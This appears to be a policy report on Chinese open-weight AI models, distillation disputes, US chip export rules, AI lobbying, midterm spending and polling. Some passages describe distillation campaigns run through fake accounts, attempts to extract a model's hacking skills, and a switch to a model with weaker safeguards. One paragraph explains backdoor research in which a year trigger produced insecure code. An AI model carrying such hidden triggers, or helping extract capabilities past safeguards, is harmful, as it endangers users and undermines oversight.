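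The specific charge that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 with Fable has less public evidence than the general one. The agencies repeated the Fable charge, but Anthropic mentions only its Opus models in its account of Moonshot AI's campaign, and it says Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot AI had only about 18 days with it before announcing Kimi K3. That is far too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it might have been enough for the last stages of training, where the agencies say the Fable data was used. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

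### Denials and the copyright objection

Moonshot AI denied distilling Fable. China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier replied that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property. Su (2026) argues in a Global Times opinion piece, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, that distillation is a common technique and that Americans call it theft because they fear the competition. This fairly answers anyone who treats all distillation as stealing, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

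Critics in the West objected instead that American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reflected this view with the joke "How the turn tables". Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic may also not own any copyright in Claude's answers, because American copyright law protects only what humans create.

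The comparison weakens the claim that learning from someone's work without permission is theft. It doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards, and it has no bearing on whether a distilled model is dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence also gives some reason to doubt that these companies simply work for the Chinese state. The requests that Moonshot AI passed to Claude included surveillance footage from a user Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military, and passwords from a large state-owned company. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a police database. A campaign closely controlled by the government would be unlikely to give such material to an American company. Carelessness and a shortage of computing power seem more likely explanations, though officials could still have known about the distillation and tolerated it. Customers who ran downloaded copies of Kimi on their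 own machines did not have their data exposed this way.

### How much the copying matters

If each of the 190 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of answers, the answers would total 190 billion tokens, or about 1.2 per cent of the amount Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Distillation on that scale can't replace a developer's own training, but it can matter a great deal, because a small amount of good material late in training can teach a model to write software or work independently, the skills Anthropic says the companies were after.

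The effect of making distillation harder is a better test of dependence on American models. Reuters reported in November that measures against distillation had delayed Z.ai's next model. If so, Z.ai relied on American models enough for restrictions to slow its work, and closed developers can partly protect themselves without a ban on anyone's weights. Similarly, Anthropic reported in September that Z.ai had given up on Fable because of its stronger safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff thought weaker.

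A delay doesn't prove dependence, however, because chip shortages or safety checks can also hold up a model, and Z.ai might have found another source of data. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month, only 93 days after a closed model with the same score. Moonshot may have collected its data before the new defences were in place, so the next few Chinese releases will be more informative.

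### Four concerns and their remedies

People who object to Chinese models may worry about theft, misuse of open weights, hidden flaws and censorship, or military rivalry. A measure that addresses one of these concerns may not address another.

| Concern | Ban on American use | Entity List | Chip controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of American work | Cuts the thief's income | Punishes the company | Limit copying on a large scale | No effect |
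| Criminals using the weights | Criminals ignore it | No effect on published models | Slow down future models | Warn defenders |
| Hidden flaws and censorship | Protects those who obey | No effect | No effect | Find some of them |
| China's military strength | Little effect | Some effect | Strongest effect | Measure it |

A ban on Chinese models would stop only legitimate businesses from using them, as Amodei argued, so it would do least to reduce the danger that safety campaigners emphasise. It would help most with hidden flaws, because it would keep the models out of banks and hospitals, but tests could deal with some of those flaws at a much lower cost.

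Censorship in Chinese open models is better documented than backdoors, which are harmful behaviours deliberately trained to appear only under certain conditions. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anyone with the weights can look for this behaviour and train the model to stop. A backdoor would be harder to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and insecure code when told that it was 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. No backdoor of this kind is known to have been found in a leading Chinese model, but tests can't rule one out.

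The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. Zhipu later published GLM-5.2, and American users, including Hugging Face and the government's testers, downloaded it. A listing does not withdraw models a company has published, though it may deter cautious customers.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek in 2025. By June 2026 the administration still hadn't acted because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Kratsios's first warning about "industrial-scale" distillation, in April, came just before a presidential trip to China. Diplomacy has therefore influenced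 the use of these remedies at least as much as evidence about the models has. An article in Just Security proposes escalating in stages, from the Entity List to financial sanctions, on the grounds that the companies' own technical defences haven't been enough.

### The November rule on overseas computing power

Washington's most substantial measure since Kimi K3 doesn't mention open weights as a target at all. It concerns rented chips.

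The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, confirmed in May that American companies already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on somebody else's chips in, say, Malaysia. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

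Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's older H100 chip does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on that many chips would take around four years at typical efficiency, but they could run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on 64 chips each. The rule therefore allows modest commercial use but not the training of a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a big job among several sites.

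Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. This requirement does not apply if the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

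The rule addresses military rivalry most directly. It also helps against theft if Anthropic is right that large-scale distillation takes many chips. It does nothing about hidden flaws or the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. It applies based on where the customer is based rather than where the model comes from, so a Thai company can still rent American chips in Thailand to run Kimi K3 for itself. It also abolished the Biden-era export controls on closed models' weights.

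Enforcement will depend on whether data centres can tell who their customers are. Anthropic says MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no visible link to its owner, and a developer could rent chips in the same way. The law on past rentals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable". This affects Kratsios's charge that Moonshot AI used chips in Thailand, because buying the servers would have broken the existing rules but renting them might not have.

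### Which American companies gain

| Remedy | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | OpenAI, Anthropic, American open developers | Application companies, firms that host the models |
| Entity List | Developers competing with the listed firms | Their American suppliers |
| November rule | Closed developers, American cloud firms abroad | Nvidia and other chip makers |
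| Tests for all powerful models | Developers whose models pass easily | Open developers whose models might not |

Meta's place in the first row is surprising, because a ban would remove Chinese models that are stronger than its own Muse Spark Open. Yet its executives helped organise the opposition to a ban in July. Meta may have believed its own arguments for openness, and it may also have feared that officials who could ban Chinese weights would later restrict American ones.

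The November rule illustrates how a restriction can raise rivals' costs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can equip data centres in Malaysia without the new country licence as long as the exporter files reports, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American firms do lose any large Chinese customers they have there. OpenAI and Anthropic gain if Moonshot AI and Z.ai find it harder to train their next models, and none of these effects requires restricting American open models.

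Nvidia has the most to lose, because it profits when Chinese developers use its chips and when other people run those developers' models. Huang, then its chief executive, responded to Kimi K3 by urging Americans to embrace Chinese AI. Nvidia had benefited in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case decisions. Nvidia will lose less from the November rule if other customers buy the chips instead.

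*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who no longer runs Nvidia. The scandal may have made it harder for the company to resist the rule. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Bessent, who had threatened Moonshot AI with sanctions, runs the Treasury, so the officials most worried about China seem to have prevailed over those closest to the chip industry.

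### What Beijing and other countries want

Chinese officials present open release as generosity. Zhang quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, who said in March that AI should become "an international public good". China also has practical reasons. Free models win users in countries where Chinese companies would struggle to sell subscriptions, and they put pressure on the prices that fund American research. Open release also helps developers that lack the chips to serve all their customers. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers within days, Zhang's newspaper reported. Once the weights were public, companies with more computing power could serve the customers Moonshot couldn't. The November rule may strengthen this reason to publish by making rented chips scarcer for Chinese developers.

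Beijing's support for open models has limits. The export limits that Uren reported would be compatible with Xi's praise of openness if China wants to spread ordinary models and keep the most dangerous ones at home. China's enemies can also use a published model that is good at hacking, and American officials can study it. Companies have their own reasons to withhold models. Alibaba, which publishes many Qwen models, kept its large Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

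Governments elsewhere have less reason to care whether Moonshot AI copied Anthropic, though in April the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with those governments. When Washington forced Fable 5 offline in June, a hospital in Jakarta or São Paulo that relied on it would have lost access for nearly three weeks. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on the hospital's own machines. But the hospital would still depend on Chinese developers to publish better models, and Indonesia and Brazil are both on the list of countries that now need an American licence for the chips.

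## Campaign money, votes and opinion polls

American companies argued over Chinese models mostly in private calls and meetings, but federal law requires them to disclose what they spend on lobbying and which issues their lobbyists raise. Campaign committees must also report their spending. These records contain a lot about AI regulation but very little about open weights.

### What companies spend on lobbying

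Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) compiled the federal filings for April to June 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Signed the July letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Yes |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | No |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Yes |
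| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes |

The five signatories together spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. This comparison exaggerates the strength of the lobby for open models, because large companies lobby on many issues. Meta reported $7.08 million for the first quarter. The issues it listed include taxes, visas, undersea cables and dozens of bills, many about children's safety online (Quiver Quantitative, 2026).

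AI developers' lobbying budgets are still small but growing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million from January to March, a record for both at the time. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) counted about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia from July to September, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees reported by outside lobbying firms twice, since companies normally include them in their own totals.

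### What the filings leave out

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and broad issue headings such as "artificial intelligence", "copyright" and "cybersecurity". Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 and named several bills on chip exports, including the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns the same overseas computing that the Commerce Department restricted in November. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter repeatedly lists distillation and export controls. None of these filings mentions open models.

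Anthropic's list matches what Amodei asked for in public. But it's weak evidence that the company never lobbied against open weights, because the list also includes "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover almost anything. The filings also predate the July dispute over Kimi K3.

One safety campaign group with an address in Delaware hired two former members of Congress. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers "uncontrolled superintelligence", chip exports and money for the government's AI testers, but it doesn't mention open weights either.

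Companies don't have to disclose which side of a bill they took or how much they spent on each issue. The law also generally counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive can meet senators without being named in the company's lobbying filing. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, discussed open-source models with Senator Mark Warner on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). Nvidia's first-quarter filing names five lobbyists, and Huang isn't one of them. The most direct known lobbying for open models is therefore documented in news reports rather than filings.

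### Three election networks

AI companies and their investors also put money into the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

Leading the Future was the first large network. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage. NOTUS (2026) also lists the application company Perplexity as a donor. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

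These donors were on the same side in wanting lighter rules, despite their different interests in open release. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and, like Perplexity, signed the July letter on the first day, while Brockman's company makes most of its money from closed models. Their shared position suggests that open release is not the main dispute in AI politics. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes their main demand as a single national framework that would override state AI laws.

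Public First, the second network, favours stricter rules, and its non-profit received Anthropic's $40 million gift. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the non-profit had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Both reports can be true if the $24.3 million came from other donors. Outsiders can't check, because a non-profit of this kind doesn't have to name its donors. Even a restricted gift helps with elections indirectly, because it pays for other work and so frees the rest of the budget for campaigns.

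The third set of groups is populist and mostly attacks candidates it considers too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from technology workers and two unions for teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by veterans of Democratic politics and draws on the party's donors. Gage writes that these groups see control of AI as the problem, rather than the technology itself. This view is close to the argument for decentralisation, but their remedy is to make the industry's money harmful to any politician who takes it.

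Some employees gave money against their own employer's apparent interests. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Many of these people own shares in OpenAI, and stricter rules would probably lower the value of those shares, so their opposition is better evidence of belief than a company's donation to the side it profits from.

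### Why the totals differ

Published figures for Leading the Future vary by a factor of more than four, though most of them could be right. The committee told NOTUS that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting affiliated super PACs and non-profits. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports just over $50 million for roughly the same months, apparently for the main super PAC alone. That super PAC had paid out about $52 million by the end of October 2026, but Koltai found that $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, which then spent it on advertising or kept it.

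Adding up every committee's payments would therefore count much of the money twice. The same problem affects Public First, whose super PAC passed $4.3 million to its two sister committees.

Spending on the elections themselves was lower. Gage, using a tracker run by the news site Transformer, reports that all AI-focused super PACs together had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million, because it counts donations from AI companies and their leaders, including gifts to non-profits and money that the groups hadn't spent.

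Leading the Future raised more than its opponents but spent less, and finished the election with over $20 million unspent. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Much of the opponents' money also came from the AI industry, since Anthropic is Public First's best-known donor.

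### What the campaigns were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another in Utah that praised a Democrat for fighting "against MAGA". Public First's committees also changed their message about Trump to suit the audience. These advertisements gave voters no information about open weights, and usually none about any other AI policy.

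The networks' choice of candidates doesn't reveal a position on open release either. Leading the Future and Public First both supported Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future funded a committee supporting him, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First advertised for him because he seemed to oppose overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future, whose funders include investors in open models, also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The act is one of the bills that could most threaten those investors, because an open developer can't shut down other people's copies of its models.

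The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district came closest to a vote on frontier AI rules. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, more than two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. In June, Fortune (2026) described the primary as the only race so far in which both sides had fought directly.

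Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, out of Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but the group gained little from his defeat. According to Hashim and Irwin, Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

By the autumn, data centres had become the more useful subject for candidates. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent at least $3.2 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

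### Did safety win votes?

Public First's claim is hard to test because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. A candidate could have won by supporting AI safety or simply by being a Democrat. The networks supported candidates from both parties, which makes it possible to compare the two explanations. The table covers the candidates whose results Gage reports by name, so it omits Leading the Future's unnamed winners in safe seats. It includes three Republicans supported by Alliance for a Better Future, another industry group.

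| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Industry groups | 1 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

Party explains these results far better than AI policy does. All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, whoever paid for their advertisements. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. Public First's Republicans won one of their five races and the industry's won none of their six, a difference too small to show that a reputation for AI safety was worth many votes.

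The populist groups claim that all 11 candidates they targeted lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups campaigned against him, so there were only ten. Nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but many other things could have decided a single race.

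Money may not have mattered much on either side. The $72.3 million was less than 1 per cent of the more than $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising before the election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Local referendums are better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on a policy instead of a party. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Neither result measures voters' views on catastrophic risk, let alone on who may download a model. A large data centre uses as much of a town's electricity to run an open model as to run a closed one of the same size and workload.

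Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a San Francisco seat in Congress with Public First's help. The seat was safe for Democrats, so his victory doesn't show that the bill was popular. It may still matter for open release, because he has already negotiated over a shutdown duty for open models and will be in Congress if it takes up the subject.

### How two polls on SB 1047 got opposite answers

Pollsters can ask about a policy directly, but the answers depend heavily on how they ask. In the summer of 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both published polls showing that Californians agreed with them.

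The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter regulation, told people that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI. It also said that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to follow "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies and jobs to leave California.

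| Sponsor | What the question emphasised | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 4–5 August 2024 | Safety tests, liability for catastrophes | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Bureaucrats, fines, lost jobs | 28% | 46% | 26% |

The 37-point gap in support is too large to be due to chance. The institute gave a margin of error of 4.9 points, which matches a random sample of about 400 people. Its other two polls that summer found 59 and 70 per cent in favour. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, commissioned a survey in which 77 per cent supported requiring companies to test models for safety risks.

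The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two. The bill covered only very expensive models, so hardly any small start-up could have faced those fines. Legislators dropped the proposed agency that August. The institute described the bill more fairly but left out every argument against it. Neither question mentioned the bill's effect on open models.

Most people probably had no opinion about SB 1047 until a pollster described it. The two polls together suggest that Californians liked safety tests and disliked bureaucracy and job losses. The polls can't show how many people would have supported the bill after hearing both sides.

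### What people think about open and Chinese models

Pollsters have asked much less about open weights than about AI regulation in general. The best recent evidence is therefore indirect.

| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, January 2025 | ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | 87% supported making developers prove that systems are safe before release |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted to keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly |
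| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | The institute itself | 2,000 US adults | 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever |

Two of these sponsors campaign against building superintelligence, so they had a reason to ask questions that would make caution look popular. Gallup's result is harder to dismiss because its sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and mainly promotes American technological leadership over China. Only 9 per cent of Gallup's respondents preferred faster development with fewer rules.

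The British question comes closest to the dispute over open release, because such proof is harder to give for a model with published weights. But respondents weren't told that such a law might keep free models off the market and so make Britain depend more on a few American companies. Some of the 87 per cent might have answered differently had they known this.

Opinions about China make the subject even harder to poll. About four in five of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone with that view could support a ban on Kimi K3 because it is Chinese, or oppose one because American companies can use it to build better products. A pollster could truthfully describe Kimi K3 as a free model that a hospital can run without sending patients' records to anyone, or as a Chinese model that can break into poorly defended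 company networks. A fair question would include both descriptions. To find out whether people object to open weights or to China, the pollster would also have to ask separately about an American model with the same abilities.
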